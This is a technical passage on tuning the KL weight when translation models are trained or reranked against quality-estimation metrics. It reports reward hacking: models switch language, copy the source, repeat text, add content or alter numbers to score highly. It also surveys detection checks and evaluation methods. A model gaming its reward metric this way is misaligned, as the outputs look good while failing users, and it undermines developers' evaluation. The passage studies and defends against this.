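*Mending the Holes* presents WALAR, a method for training translation models with GRPO without human translations. Its reward is based on MetricX-24, used as a quality estimation (QE) metric, with scores from −25 (worst) to 0 (best). With this score as the only reward, the outputs degenerated in several ways, which the paper illustrates with Chinese translations of an English sentence about gymnastics.

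| Failure | Output | MetricX | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong language | A Korean translation | −2.36 | 97.90 |
| No translation | An English paraphrase of the source | −3.08 | 99.19 |
| Added content | Chinese, with an invented clause about athletes not having to worry | −2.05 | 81.06 |
| Repetition | The same Chinese translation twice | −2.91 | 89.97 |

(The paper prints the 99.19 with a minus sign, presumably by mistake.) For another sentence, an English paraphrase of the English source scored −0.66 on MetricX, close to perfect. The paper also describes models that learned to copy the source word for word, and a QE model gives these copies a perfect score.

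The paper doesn't give the score of a correct translation, so these examples don't prove that the bad outputs would score higher. *Improving Machine Translation with Human Feedback* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2024) provides a direct comparison. For a Chinese heading about drinking Red Label whisky, an early COMET QE model gave the correct English translation 2.84. It gave a German translation 4.58, and an English one that added five invented rules for responsible drinking 5.60.

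Repeating a translation can raise its score because MetricX-24 and xCOMET can score a translation with or without a reference, and they receive all the texts joined into one input. The second copy therefore looks like a reference that matches the translation perfectly. In an early WALAR experiment, a model with 0.5 billion parameters repeated its translation in every output, but larger models didn't.

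A language identification classifier, which predicts the language of a text, detects outputs in the wrong language, including copied sources. It is less reliable when an output mixes languages. Added content and repetition usually raise the length ratio, which is the length of the output divided by that of the source or a human translation.

A developer can also detect repetition by measuring the share of word or token sequences that occur more than once in an output. *Translation with Thought* penalizes repeated sequences of 20 tokens in its models' reasoning, but that length would miss many repeats in translations. If a model outputs a 30-token translation twice, about 27% of the 20-token sequences are repeats, but if the translation has 19 tokens or fewer, none are. Shorter sequences would work better for single sentences.

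### Adding the checks to the reward

WALAR adds two checks to the MetricX score. A language check gives any output in the wrong language the minimum reward of −25. A word-alignment check uses embeddings to pair source words with words in the translation, then combines the shares of source and translation words that were paired. Omissions leave source words unpaired, and invented content leaves translation words unpaired.

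The researchers tested these checks on LLaMAX3-8B-Alpaca, a multilingual translation model, in 1,414 language directions. They trained every version with the same settings, including a KL weight of 0.01, so the run with MetricX alone also had a KL penalty. In the table, spBLEU is a multilingual version of BLEU, and wrong-language outputs get an xCOMET score of zero. Both scores are averages over translation from and into seven languages.

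| Reward | Wrong language | Tokens per translation | spBLEU | xCOMET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 7.67% | 83 | 17.3 | 67.6 |
| MetricX | 92.43% | 40 | 2.4 | 0.1 |
| MetricX and language check | 3.96% | 79 | 13.0 | 71.9 |
| MetricX and both checks | 4.44% | 65 | 19.5 | 71.3 |
| Human translation | 0.00% | 62 | – | – |

When trained with MetricX alone, the model almost stopped translating into the requested language. Adding the language check fixed that and raised xCOMET, but spBLEU stayed well below its starting value. The paper attributes the low spBLEU to added content. Output lengths only partly support this explanation, because outputs were even longer before training. Adding the word-alignment check brought the length close to that of the human translations and raised spBLEU by more than six points, but lowered xCOMET slightly.

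Human annotators confirmed the improvement in two translation directions. For Azerbaijani–Portuguese, they preferred the fully trained model to the untrained one on 42% of translations and judged 34% to be ties. For English–Kannada, they preferred it on 51% and judged 39% to be ties.

Once one of these checks becomes part of the reward, models can exploit it too, so it is no longer independent evidence that the outputs are good. For example, copied source words align perfectly with themselves, so rewarding word alignment encouraged outputs that mixed the two languages. The language classifier often missed these outputs, and the researchers had to add a tool that finds passages in another language and removes them before scoring.

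### How little the KL penalty cost

The KL penalty failed to prevent the language switch partly because the untrained model already made this mistake in 7.67% of its outputs, and the penalty does little against errors that the reference model finds likely. Suppose that training only changed how often the model used the wrong language, and left the relative probabilities of the wrong-language outputs, and of the others, as they were. If we treat the measured rates as probabilities, the divergence is

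$$0.924\ln\frac{0.924}{0.077}+0.076\ln\frac{0.076}{0.923}\approx 2.1\text{ nats}$$

This is the smallest divergence that could produce such a change. The actual divergence was probably larger, because the untrained model would rarely have used the wrong language in some translation directions. Still, 2.1 nats per sentence is only half of what best-of-200 can reach. At β = 0.01, the penalty for it is 0.021 on GRPO's normalized scale, where scores for the same sentence typically differ by about 1. The weight would have to be nearly 0.5 for the penalty on the switch to equal one standard deviation of the metric score.

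The penalty was also weak because the paper uses the common $r-\log r-1$ formula in the loss, which never pushes an overproduced output down by more than β. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a KL weight of 0.01 in standard GRPO gives little protection against a flawed metric, but it doesn't show that a stronger penalty would fail too.

### Why a copied source can escape

An output that copies the source sentence can have a surprisingly high log-probability. Web training data often contains pairs whose target side is just the untranslated source, so a translation model learns to copy occasionally. The first few copied tokens are improbable, but the rest are easy to predict.

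If a model copies a 25-token source instead of translating it, the reference model might give the first copied token a probability of 0.001, the second 0.3 and each of the others 0.99. The log-probability of the copy is then −6.91 − 1.20 − 0.23, or about −8.3. A good translation of the same length with an average of −0.4 per token has a log-probability of −10. The copy therefore has the higher likelihood, whether summed or averaged, and if it also gets a perfect QE score, it ranks above the translation at any positive β.

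The reference model would still copy this sentence only about once in 4,000 samples, because many different good translations share most of the probability. A list of 200 samples would contain a copy about 5% of the time. Training is riskier because rewarding one copy makes the next more likely. A policy that always copied this sentence would have a divergence of 8.3 nats, which gives a penalty of only 0.083 at β = 0.01. The penalty can also be small for a translation into the wrong language, since its later tokens are easy to predict once the first few have set the language.

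*Mending the Holes* does not report the KL divergence of its models or the likelihood of the copies, so it is unclear how much of the failure came from the copies being likely and how much from the penalty being weak.

### Log-probability as a hallucination detector

Log-probability does detect some serious failures. In the hallucination study described earlier, Guerreiro and colleagues found that it beat even purpose-built methods, such as detectors based on unusual attention patterns. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, used another internal signal, the relative contribution of each token to the output. On English–Chinese and German–English translation, their detector beat classifiers based on quality estimation.

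These findings are compatible with copies having high likelihood. Hallucinations tend to have low probability because the source gives the model little help in predicting them, whereas a copy is easy to predict because it depends entirely on the source. Likelihood therefore complements rules about length and language. He and colleagues name hallucinations as an error that such rules can't reliably catch, and likelihood is good at detecting them.

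The log-probability has to come from the reference model, because a policy that has learned to output a stock sentence half the time assigns that sentence a log-probability of about −0.7, even if the reference model assigns it −60.

### Metrics that move apart

A fall in a lexical score while the optimized metric rises is a useful warning because developers can spot it without knowing what kind of error to look for. As mentioned earlier, *Translation with Thought* reports such a drop in BLEU. It occurred in GRPO training on 20,000 examples from ten domains, with COMET or CometKiwi alone as the reward for translation quality. When BLEU was added to the reward, the metrics rose together. The paper doesn't state which β was used in the run where BLEU fell, so it isn't clear whether a larger one would have helped.

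He and colleagues provide more detailed figures. For each source sentence, they sampled eight translations, picked the one with the highest QE score and fine-tuned the model on it, then repeated the process with the new model. They used no KL penalty, so the weight was effectively zero. One round can make an output at most about eight times as probable, but over the 20 rounds they used for NLLB-200 these factors could multiply to about $10^{18}$. These are the results for NLLB-200 in four directions with less training data, using an early COMET QE model as the reward:

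| Direction | COMET before | COMET after | BLEURT before | BLEURT after | chrF before | chrF after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–Ukrainian | 83.1 | 85.2 | 70.2 | 72.5 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
| Ukrainian–English | 71.1 | 64.7 | 62.7 | 33.2 | 45.3 | 10.2 |
| Ukrainian–Czech | 73.2 | 70.5 | 61.5 | 29.7 | 36.6 | 10.2 |
| Czech–Ukrainian | 57.3 | 73.8 | 43.4 | 30.1 | 25.7 | 10.3 |
| Average | 71.2 | 73.6 | 59.4 | 41.4 | 39.5 | 20.7 |

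Three of the four translation directions collapsed, mostly into the wrong language, yet average COMET rose by 2.4 points. COMET rose by 16.5 points for Czech–Ukrainian, even though this version compares the output with a human translation. BLEURT and chrF revealed the problem, but their averages hid the improvement in English–Ukrainian. Developers of multilingual systems should therefore check each direction separately.

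A check halfway through training can miss problems that appear later. He et al. found that length and language errors could stay rare through the early and middle stages of training and then surge.

To remedy this, they excluded candidates in the wrong language or with an unusual length ratio. In the experiment above, this raised average BLEURT to 65.9 and chrF to 49.8, both well above the untrained model's scores. In a test with a different base model, professional translators rated the output of the version with these rules at least as good as the untrained model's for 92.5% of English–Chinese and 87.3% of Chinese–English sentences.

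The rules didn't always help. With another QE metric, UniTE, and more training data, average BLEURT for NLLB-200 fell from 61.2 to 61.0 without the rules and to 60.5 with them. He et al. suspect the cause was errors that affect neither length nor language.

The length rule is also too strict to use as an alarm. He et al. chose a range that covers only the most common half of the length ratios in the training data, so about half of the human translations in that data would fail it. That is acceptable for choosing one of eight candidates, but monitoring needs a wider range.

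A lexical score also hardly reacts to a small error that changes the meaning, such as a wrong digit.

### Wrong numbers and names

Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, found many errors in numbers and names when they used COMET to select translations. They drew 100 samples per sentence from German–English and English–German models and picked one by MBR decoding, which has no explicit likelihood term. One selected translation changed the year a musician left his band from 1970 to 1980, and another misspelled the name of the Algerian president Tebboune as "Tebboene". MBR decoding selected translations with errors like these even when most of the samples had the correct number or name.

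To measure how often this happened, Amrhein and Sennrich extracted and compared the numbers in each source and translation, then checked the mismatches by hand to separate real errors from false alarms. About 4.5% of numbers were wrong when BLEU or chrF++ was used to select translations, compared with 7.2% for the 2020 version of COMET and 16.6% for a 2021 version trained on MQM scores.

Beam search matched the numbers in the source better than any of the MBR methods, which suggests that favoring probable text helps. But the MBR candidates came from unrestricted sampling and probably contained more errors, which could also explain the difference.

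A likelihood term penalizes a wrong digit only moderately. If the reference model gives "1970" a probability of 0.97 and "1980" a probability of 0.005, their log-probabilities differ by 5.3 nats. With a weight of β = 0.01, the wrong year still gets the higher total score if the metric scores it more than 0.053 above the correct one.

Comparing numbers automatically takes little effort and needs no human translation, but it raises false alarms when "15" becomes "fifteen" or "3 pm" becomes "15:00". In this study, it wrongly flagged about 3% of numbers. It also misses numbers that are correct but attached to the wrong thing. Names are harder to check because their spelling can change between languages. Amrhein and Sennrich compared people's names with those in a human translation, but even a second human translation scored only 74 to 78, where 100 is perfect agreement.

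### Signs that the weight is too high

The usual sign of an excessive KL weight is that training achieves nothing. The policy's KL divergence stays near zero, and most of its outputs are identical to the reference model's. In the chat experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, for example, a KL weight of 0.25 or more left the true reward slightly below its starting value. *Translation with Thought* tested weights up to β = 0.05 and didn't reach that point. Its average of BLEU, COMET and CometKiwi was 62.47 before reinforcement learning, 64.85 with the best weight (β = 0.005), and still 64.39 with the largest.

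If little changes during training, β may be too high, but the learning rate may also be too low, or the sampled translations may be so similar that the metric can't distinguish them. Repeating a short run with a smaller β can show whether β is the cause. For a reranker, the developer can count how often it picks the most probable candidate on the list. If it almost always does, the metric has hardly any influence.

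In a reranker that uses summed log-probability, a high weight also favors short outputs. The exact search by Stahlberg and Byrne, described earlier, is the extreme case because it selected outputs by likelihood alone, and 51.8% of them were empty. BLEU was 2.1, compared with 30.3 for beam search, and the outputs were 6% as long as the human translations. The problem was worst for long sentences, and almost all of those above 40 tokens got an empty output.

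Banning empty outputs isn't enough. When Stahlberg and Byrne required translations to be longer than a quarter of the source, many outputs were still less than half as long as the source. Dividing the log-probability by length worked better, raising exact search's length ratio from 0.74 to 1.03 and its BLEU from 27.2 to 36.4 on the part of the test set where they could compare the methods. However, ordinary beam search without the division scored 37.0, so the most probable translations of normal length weren't the best ones either.

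The average length ratio can hide a small number of empty outputs. If 2% of translations are empty and the rest have normal lengths, the average falls only from 1.00 to 0.98. Counting the outputs with a very low ratio is more informative, but it still misses translations that omit one clause and add an invented one of similar length.

### When both terms favor short outputs

The metric can also cause short outputs. *Penalizing Length* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested MetricX-24 and CometKiwi on pairs of translations that differed in length. A language model rephrased professional translations, and the researchers kept only pairs that two bilingual raters considered equally good. An unbiased metric would score the shorter translation higher in half of the pairs.

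| Metric | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-24 | 56.0% | 51.7% |
| CometKiwi | 50.4% | 60.4% |

These averages over ten languages combine very different results. CometKiwi scored the shorter translation higher in 75.7% of pairs for Japanese–English but in only 41.8% for English–German. The bias tended to grow with the difference in length, and for some language pairs it exceeded 80%.

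In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored translations they considered error-free, of passages one to five segments long. On a 100-point scale, the longest passages scored 4.0 to 8.0 points lower than the shortest on MetricX-24 and 1.5 to 5.6 points lower on CometKiwi. A prompted Gemini model also tended to score longer passages lower. The researchers attribute MetricX's bias to a shortage of long, error-free translations in its training data.

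When the metric and the summed log-probability both favor short outputs, no positive β removes the bias. Averaging the log-probability per token corrects only the likelihood term. The fitted length feature described earlier can offset the bias in both terms, as long as the target used to fit it doesn't have the same bias.

A low length ratio can occur when β is too high or too low. WALAR's model trained on MetricX alone produced outputs about a third shorter than the human translations, although its problem was too little restraint. Some of that difference may come from the switch of language, because some languages need fewer tokens than others. With a reranker, the developer can rescore the stored lists at β = 0. If the winners become longer, the likelihood term was shortening them. If they stay short, the cause is the metric or the candidate list. For a trained policy, short outputs with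 a high KL divergence suggest that the metric is the cause.

### What to monitor

Two of the checks below need a definition. For repeated-output entropy, let $f(o)$ be the share of test sentences for which the system's output is exactly $o$:

$$H=-\sum_{o}f(o)\ln f(o)$$

If all outputs are different, $H$ equals the logarithm of the number of sentences, or 8.0 for a test set of 3,003. The hotel review that replaced over a third of the translations in the BLEURT experiment would lower it to about 5.7 if all the other outputs were different. For models that reason before translating, $H$ should be calculated only on the translations, because the reasoning can be repetitive even when translation quality has improved. In an early experiment in *Translation with Thought*, where this happened, three stock phrases made up 73% of the Chinese–English reasoning texts.

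KL per token is the log-ratio between the policy and the reference model, summed over a set of sampled outputs and divided by their total number of tokens. Dividing by length makes it easier to compare sentences with paragraphs, but it can make a serious change look small. A language switch that adds 2.1 nats to the log-ratio adds only about 0.05 nats per token in a 40-token output. A reranker has no trained policy, so the nearest equivalent is how far the average log-probability per token of the outputs it selects falls below that of the reference model's ordinary outputs.

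None of these checks has a threshold that suits every system. The most useful comparison is with the reference model's results on the same sentences, separately for each language direction. Running the checks on human translations, where available, shows how often they raise false alarms.

| Check | Sign that β is too low | Sign that β is too high | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical score (BLEU or chrF) | Falls while the optimized metric rises | Stays at the reference model's level, or falls with output length | Small errors in meaning; good paraphrases also lower it |
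| Language identification rate | Fewer outputs in the requested language | No change | Mixed-language text; errors in languages with little data |
| Length ratio | Rises with added or repeated text, or falls if the metric favors short outputs | Very short or empty outputs in reranking | Additions and omissions of similar length |
| Repeated-output entropy | Falls as stock sentences spread | Falls if many outputs are empty | Copied sources, which all differ; stock sentences with small variations |
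| KL per token | Keeps climbing | Stays near zero | A shift toward errors that the reference model already makes |
| Number match with the source | Falls | No change | Correct numbers in the wrong place |

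## Choosing the weight without circular evaluation

To choose β, a developer has to judge the outputs at several values and compare them. The metric in the objective is the most convenient judge, but it always favors the smallest weight. The KL-penalized optimum $\pi^{*}$ shows why. Write λ for 1/β, and let $Y$ be any score that a developer might use as a yardstick. Differentiating the average of $Y$ gives

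$$\frac{d}{d\lambda}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi^{*}}[Y]=\operatorname{Cov}_{\pi^{*}}(Y,R)$$

Lowering β therefore raises the average of $Y$ as long as outputs with higher metric scores also tend to have higher values of $Y$. If $Y$ is the metric itself, the covariance becomes the variance of $R$, which is never negative, so a sweep selects the smallest β in the grid regardless of translation quality. Reranking has the same problem because β = 0 always selects the candidate with the highest metric score for each sentence.

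A related metric causes a less obvious mistake. Suppose its score is the true quality $Q$ plus an error $E$:

$$\operatorname{Cov}(Y,R)=\operatorname{Cov}(Q,R)+\operatorname{Cov}(E,R)$$

If quality rises and then falls as β decreases, it peaks where the first term reaches zero. If the related metric tends to overrate the same outputs as $R$, the second term is still positive there, so the metric keeps rising past the peak and the developer picks a β that is too low.

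### An invented sweep

The four candidates from the earlier example show both mistakes. The table adds two more sets of invented numbers: scores from a related metric and human ratings from 0 to 100.

| β | Selected translation | Optimized metric | Related metric | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | A, faithful | 0.82 | 0.80 | 88 |
| 0.01 | B, paraphrase | 0.86 | 0.83 | 92 |
| 0.005 | C, number missing | 0.88 | 0.85 | 55 |
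| 0.001 | D, degenerate | 0.93 | 0.41 | 3 |

Choosing β by the optimized metric gives 0.001, where the output is gibberish. The related metric gives the gibberish a low score but also fails to penalize the omission, so choosing by it gives 0.005. Only the human ratings lead to 0.01. As β falls from 0.02 to 0.005, both metrics rise at every step, which a developer could easily mistake for confirmation that the output is improving.

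### Held-out metrics against human ratings

Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested whether switching to a different metric solves the problem. They drew 128 translations per sentence from Gemini 1.0 Pro and selected one by MBR decoding or QE reranking, repeating this with many different metrics. They also tried ensembles, which pick the candidate with the best average rank across several metrics. The baseline was greedy decoding, which takes the most probable token at each step.

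Raters marked MQM errors in translations of 400 segments for each of six language pairs. The same rater marked all the translations of a given segment, so differences between raters couldn't favor one method. In the table, metric scores are averaged over 14 language pairs and human scores over these six. Lower is better for MetricX and the human error score.

| Selection method | MetricX | XCOMET-XXL | chrF | Human error score |
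|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 1.58 | 82.3 | 57.2 | 1.52 |
| MBR with MetricX | 0.66 | 85.5 | 50.3 | 1.59 |
| Reranking with MetricX-QE | 0.90 | 84.4 | 49.3 | 1.77 |
| Ensemble with lexical metrics | 1.09 | 85.2 | 57.4 | 1.27 |
| Ensemble without lexical metrics | 0.97 | 85.8 | 56.1 | 1.28 |

None of these selections used XCOMET-XXL, so it is a held-out metric for every row. Its scores rose by about three points for both MBR with MetricX and the ensembles, but raters saw an improvement only in the ensembles. Its scores also rose for MetricX-QE reranking, which raters found significantly worse than greedy decoding.

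Scores on two other learned metrics, COMET-22 and BLEURT, did fall slightly when MetricX or MetricX-QE was used to select outputs. A held-out learned metric can therefore be right, but a developer without human ratings wouldn't know which metric to trust.

The raters' marks suggest that the problem was accuracy. MBR with MetricX reduced errors of style, terminology and local conventions, but the score for accuracy errors rose from 0.80 to 0.98. In one example, a seller says that an order hasn't shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MBR with MetricX and MBR with XCOMET-XXL both selected a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. CometKiwi and COMET-22 scored this translation lower than the greedy one, and the ensembles did not select it.

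Earlier human evaluations favored MBR with a single metric. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that raters preferred it because it made translations more fluent, and that newer models' translations have little room to become more fluent. Their study used one translation model and one rater per translation. It had no likelihood term, so it offers evidence about how to evaluate translations but not about the best β.

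### Metric interference and MINTADJUST

Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025), in *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, use the term metric interference for evaluating a system's outputs with the same metric that shaped them, or a related one. In the milder of the two cases they studied, they used a QE metric to select 80,000 training examples from a pool of 10 million. This beat random selection on most metrics, but each QE metric gave its highest score to the model trained on its own selection, so the scores couldn't show which filter was best.

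MBR decoding caused much stronger interference. The researchers sampled 20 English–Chinese translations per sentence from a 7-billion-parameter Tower model. MBR with COMET raised COMET from 87.22 to 88.38 and improved MetricX and xCOMET, but chrF fell from 43.23 to 39.75. Translations whose chrF score did not change still gained almost two COMET points on average. MBR with BLEURT also inflated COMET scores, but less.

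COMET's scores also shifted relative to human ratings. At WMT 2024, a Tower system that used MBR with COMET ranked first in all 11 language pairs on automatic metrics, but not in human evaluation.

MINTADJUST is a correction that needs no human ratings:

1. Collect translations from one or more systems that did not use the interfering metric.
2. Score them with the interfering metric and with a set of other metrics.
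3. Train a regression model, here a random forest, to predict the interfering metric's score from the other scores.
4. For the affected system, replace the interfering metric's score with the prediction.

The prediction estimates the score COMET would normally give a translation with those other scores. Pombal and colleagues tested it on the WMT 2024 data, using pairs of systems that included the affected Tower system. The table shows how well each score matched human raters' judgments of which system was better, where 1 is perfect agreement. "Strong systems" refers to GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

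| Score | Against all systems | Against strong systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET, uncorrected | 0.8277 | 0.6775 |
| MetricX | 0.8219 | 0.6522 |
| Average of the other metrics, scaled per sentence | 0.8190 | 0.6757 |
| MINTADJUST | 0.8278 | 0.6846 |

The gain over uncorrected COMET is negligible across all systems and small among strong ones. For English–Ukrainian, the correction lowered agreement from 0.81 to 0.72. A version that used only reference-based metrics and learned from all the other systems reached 0.8656, but it was the best of many versions compared on the same test data. Switching to MetricX alone would have been worse than keeping COMET.

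MINTADJUST's inputs are also its main limitation. Optimizing COMET inflates related metrics too, so the prediction is still somewhat too high.

To choose β, a developer could train the correction on the reference model's ordinary translations and apply it at each weight. A growing gap between the actual and predicted scores would suggest exploitation. Pombal and colleagues evaluated finished systems, so this method is untested for a weight sweep.

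### What makes a metric independent

Most learned translation metrics have similar architectures and are trained on the same WMT ratings, so a different name or publisher is little evidence that a metric's errors differ from those of the metric being optimized.

How well a second metric protects against circular evaluation depends on how strongly its errors correlate with the first metric's. Suppose the two metrics' errors are roughly normally distributed with equal spread and correlation ρ. If optimization selects translations that the first metric overrates by 0.04 on average, the second will overrate them by 0.04ρ on average. At ρ = 0.5, half of the first metric's overrating still looks like improvement on the second. The correlation between the metrics' scores doesn't give ρ, because the scores of two good metrics also correlate through the real quality they both measure.

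Metrics from different families can still share severe errors. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) selected stand-in references for WMT 2026 from the output of seven translation models. The first selector combined the rankings of MetricX-24 and CometKiwi. A language identifier flagged 154 of the 3,277 selected documents as being in the wrong language, although nine of these were Indonesian texts mistaken for Malay. In one Kazakh translation task, a fluent Russian text had the best score on MetricX, CometKiwi and xCOMET, so no weighting of the three metrics would have rejected it.

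Names may be another common blind spot. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) inserted errors into human reference translations and checked how eight lexical and learned metrics responded. None detected wrong names. The errors were in the references rather than the translations, but Amrhein and Sennrich found that COMET also misses misspelled names in translations.

A lexical metric can also lose its independence if one of the systems being evaluated wrote some of the references. GPT-5.5 produced 23% of Kanojia and colleagues' references. It had the highest chrF score against those references, but only the eighth-highest human score.

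### Comparing the yardsticks

| Yardstick | Cost | Remaining bias | Likely effect on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned metric of another family | Low | Errors shared through training data | Too low |
| Lexical metric | Very low, given human translations | Low scores for good paraphrases | Too high |
| Language-model judge | Moderate | Order effects, higher scores for similar models | Too low if the reward came from a similar model |
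| KL limit fixed in advance | Almost none | No information about quality | Unknown |
| Simulated "true" metric | Moderate | Differences between the simulation and people | Unknown |
| Human ratings of finalists | High | Rater noise and small samples | Imprecise, but little systematic bias |

A learned metric and a lexical one tend to err in opposite directions, so together they can give a plausible range for β. In the ratings by Kovacs and colleagues, chrF correlated only weakly with human scores for individual translations, with a rank correlation of 0.04 for both Chinese–English and English–German, compared with 0.34 and 0.13 for xCOMET-XL. A small fall in chrF also doesn't rule out improvement, since one ensemble lost two points of chrF but tied for the best human score.

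The Amsterdam team's test showed that language-model judges are now considerably better than QE metrics at comparing good translations. But the choice of judge matters. When Wu and colleagues swapped the order of the two translations, the verdict changed in 10% to 18% of pairs with GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and in about half with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

*Hy-MT3* compares a judge that follows a scoring rubric with ten human annotators on 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations. The judge scored 59.9%, higher than seven of the annotators and the annotator average of 54.7%. But a judge can't independently evaluate outputs it helped select. When Pombal and colleagues used the judge Prometheus 2 for MBR decoding, the scores it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06 while COMET and chrF fell.

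A KL limit fixed in advance avoids circularity because it requires no quality score, but the procedure gives no way to tell whether the limit is a good one. A fixed β may even be the wrong kind of limit. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a penalty that weakened over successive training rounds gave clearly better results than a constant one. Periodically replacing the reference model with the current policy gave even better results.

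That comparison, like the experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used a reward model as a simulated "true" metric in place of human judgment. With such a metric, researchers can score any number of outputs and plot the full curve of quality against β. Developers can use these curves to see how the best weight changes as the candidate list grows or the metric being optimized gets worse. The specific value of the best weight is less trustworthy, because people may object to errors that neither the optimized metric nor the reward model penalizes.

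### Soft best-of-N and HedgeTune

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) presents HedgeTune, which uses a set of true-quality scores to find the best setting for a reranker. It was developed for best-of-N and soft best-of-N, among other methods. Soft best-of-N returns a candidate with probability proportional to $\exp(\lambda R)$, where λ corresponds to 1/β. At λ = 0 it returns a random sample, and as λ grows it approaches ordinary best-of-N.

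The hacking threshold is the setting beyond which true quality falls even though the metric score and the KL divergence keep rising. For best-of-N, Khalaf and colleagues prove that expected true quality either moves in one direction or has a single turning point. If an algorithm finds a peak, there is therefore no higher one elsewhere.

HedgeTune works as follows:

1. Sample outputs from the reference model and obtain a metric score and a true-quality score for each.
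2. Convert the metric scores to percentiles $u$ between 0 and 1. This removes the metric's scale.
3. Estimate how expected true quality changes with the setting.
4. Find the setting where that rate of change is zero, using a standard numerical method such as bisection.

For soft best-of-N, the condition in the last step is that the covariance between true quality and $u$ is zero among the returned outputs. This is the covariance rule from the start of the section, with true quality as the yardstick. For ordinary best-of-N, the winner's percentile has density $Nu^{N-1}$, and the condition is

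$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,(1+N\ln u)\,u^{N-1}\,du=0$$

where $r(u)$ is the average true quality of outputs at percentile $u$.

An invented curve makes this concrete. Let $r(u)=u-0.5u^{50}$. Quality follows the metric closely up to about the 93rd percentile and then drops, reaching 0.5 for the highest-scoring outputs. The expected quality of the winner is

$$f(N)=\frac{N}{N+1}-\frac{0.5N}{N+50}$$

This is 0.49 for one sample, 0.83 for 11, 0.73 for 50 and 0.60 for 200. It peaks at $N$ = 11.25, so the best list has 11 candidates. A list of 200 would look better by the metric alone, because the winner's average percentile keeps rising with $N$.

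Khalaf and colleagues first tested the method on 60,000 answers to one prompt, with a metric that was wrong only about the highest-scoring ones. When it was wrong about the top 5%, a well-chosen λ gave 10% more true reward than best-of-N once there were about 50 answers to choose from. They then trained small reward models on labels from a larger one, which they treated as the truth. Where the small models led to exploitation, tuning λ or $N$ preserved the peak true reward. Where a small model disagreed with the truth from the start, the best setting was λ = 0, which ignores the metric.

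Needing true-quality scores is a bigger obstacle in translation. Khalaf and colleagues had 12,600 scored answers per prompt, which no one could afford to collect from human raters. Random samples also contain few of the outputs that matter most, because the winner among 200 candidates is typically in the top 0.5% of scores, and 500 random translations would include only two or three that high. A developer should therefore have people rate translations selected at several values of λ. A stronger metric or a language-model judge could supply the scores instead, but the errors it shares with the metric being optimized would then affect the result.

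Evidence from robotics also supports an intermediate optimum. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft best-of-N with 75 candidates for robot control. Safe task completion was 43.8% without selection. The better settings raised it by eight or nine percentage points, while a very soft setting lost most of this gain. No single setting was best on both success and safety for every type of scoring error.

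### A tuning protocol

A practical procedure uses automatic scores to narrow the choice and people to make it.

1. **Fix the grid and the decision rule.** Include zero and a value large enough that the outputs barely differ from the reference model's. Decide in advance what to do if people can't distinguish the finalists, for example by taking the larger β.
2. **Split the data.** Use one part for screening, another for the human comparison and a third for the final test. Keep all segments of a document in the same part, and cover every language direction and domain that matters. Use reference translations that neither the system nor its metric helped to produce.
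3. **Produce outputs for every weight.** For a reranker, rescore the stored candidate lists. For a trained policy, fix the rule for choosing a checkpoint as well, because the checkpoint can hide the effect of β.
4. **Discard weights that fail the degeneracy checks.** These are the monitoring checks from the previous section.
5. **Choose two or three finalists.** One sensible pair is the weight favored by a learned metric of another family and the weight favored by a lexical metric. Add the reference model's ordinary output as a baseline.
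6. **Run a blind comparison.** Show raters the translations of the same source side by side, in random order and without system names. Allow ties.
7. **Test the winner once on the third part of the data.** Don't return to the grid if the result is disappointing, or this part becomes tuning data too.
8. **Report the whole curve.** Give the optimized metric, the other metrics, the KL divergence and the failed checks at every weight, along with the human results and their uncertainty.

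The separate final test is necessary because the weight that scores best in a comparison usually does so partly by luck. If nine weights were equally good and their measured scores had independent errors, the best score would be about 1.5 standard errors too high on average. Real weights produce many of the same outputs, so the bias is usually smaller. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) derives a related error bound for choosing among $M$ checkpoints that the developer fixed beforehand. The bound grows with $\log M$ when the same data are used for selection and evaluation.

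Kanojia and colleagues' work illustrates the fourth step. They subtracted a penalty from the score of any candidate that the language identifier placed in the wrong language. As they raised the penalty's strength from 0 to 0.5, 1, 2 and 3, the number of flagged documents fell from 162 to 18, 12, 5 and 0. The average MetricX score, on its 25-point scale, got only about 0.05 worse. A developer relying on MetricX would have seen this slight loss but not the drop in flagged documents.

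### How many comparisons are enough

If two weights are equally good, each should win half of the untied comparisons. To detect a true preference rate $p$ with 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the number of untied pairs needed is approximately

$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\times0.5+0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p-0.5}\right)^{2}$$

An 80% power means that a real preference of this size would produce a significant result four times out of five.

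| True preference | Untied pairs needed |
|---|---|
| 52–48 | 4,900 |
| 55–45 | 780 |
| 60–40 | 190 |
| 65–35 | 85 |
| 70–30 | 47 |

A comparison of 50 pairs can reliably detect only a preference of about 70–30 or stronger. In the NLLB-200 study by Garcia-Estrada and colleagues, ties left about 25 pairs for Bengali, so the comparison was likely to detect only a preference of about 77–23 or stronger.

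If raters call 20% of pairs ties, getting 780 untied pairs takes about 980 comparisons. Neighboring weights often produce identical translations, which raters can skip. If half of the outputs are identical, the developer needs nearly 2,000 source segments, but people still rate only about 980 pairs. Comparing three finalists with each other requires a stricter significance level, which raises the number of untied pairs needed to detect a 55–45 preference from 780 to about 1,040 per comparison.

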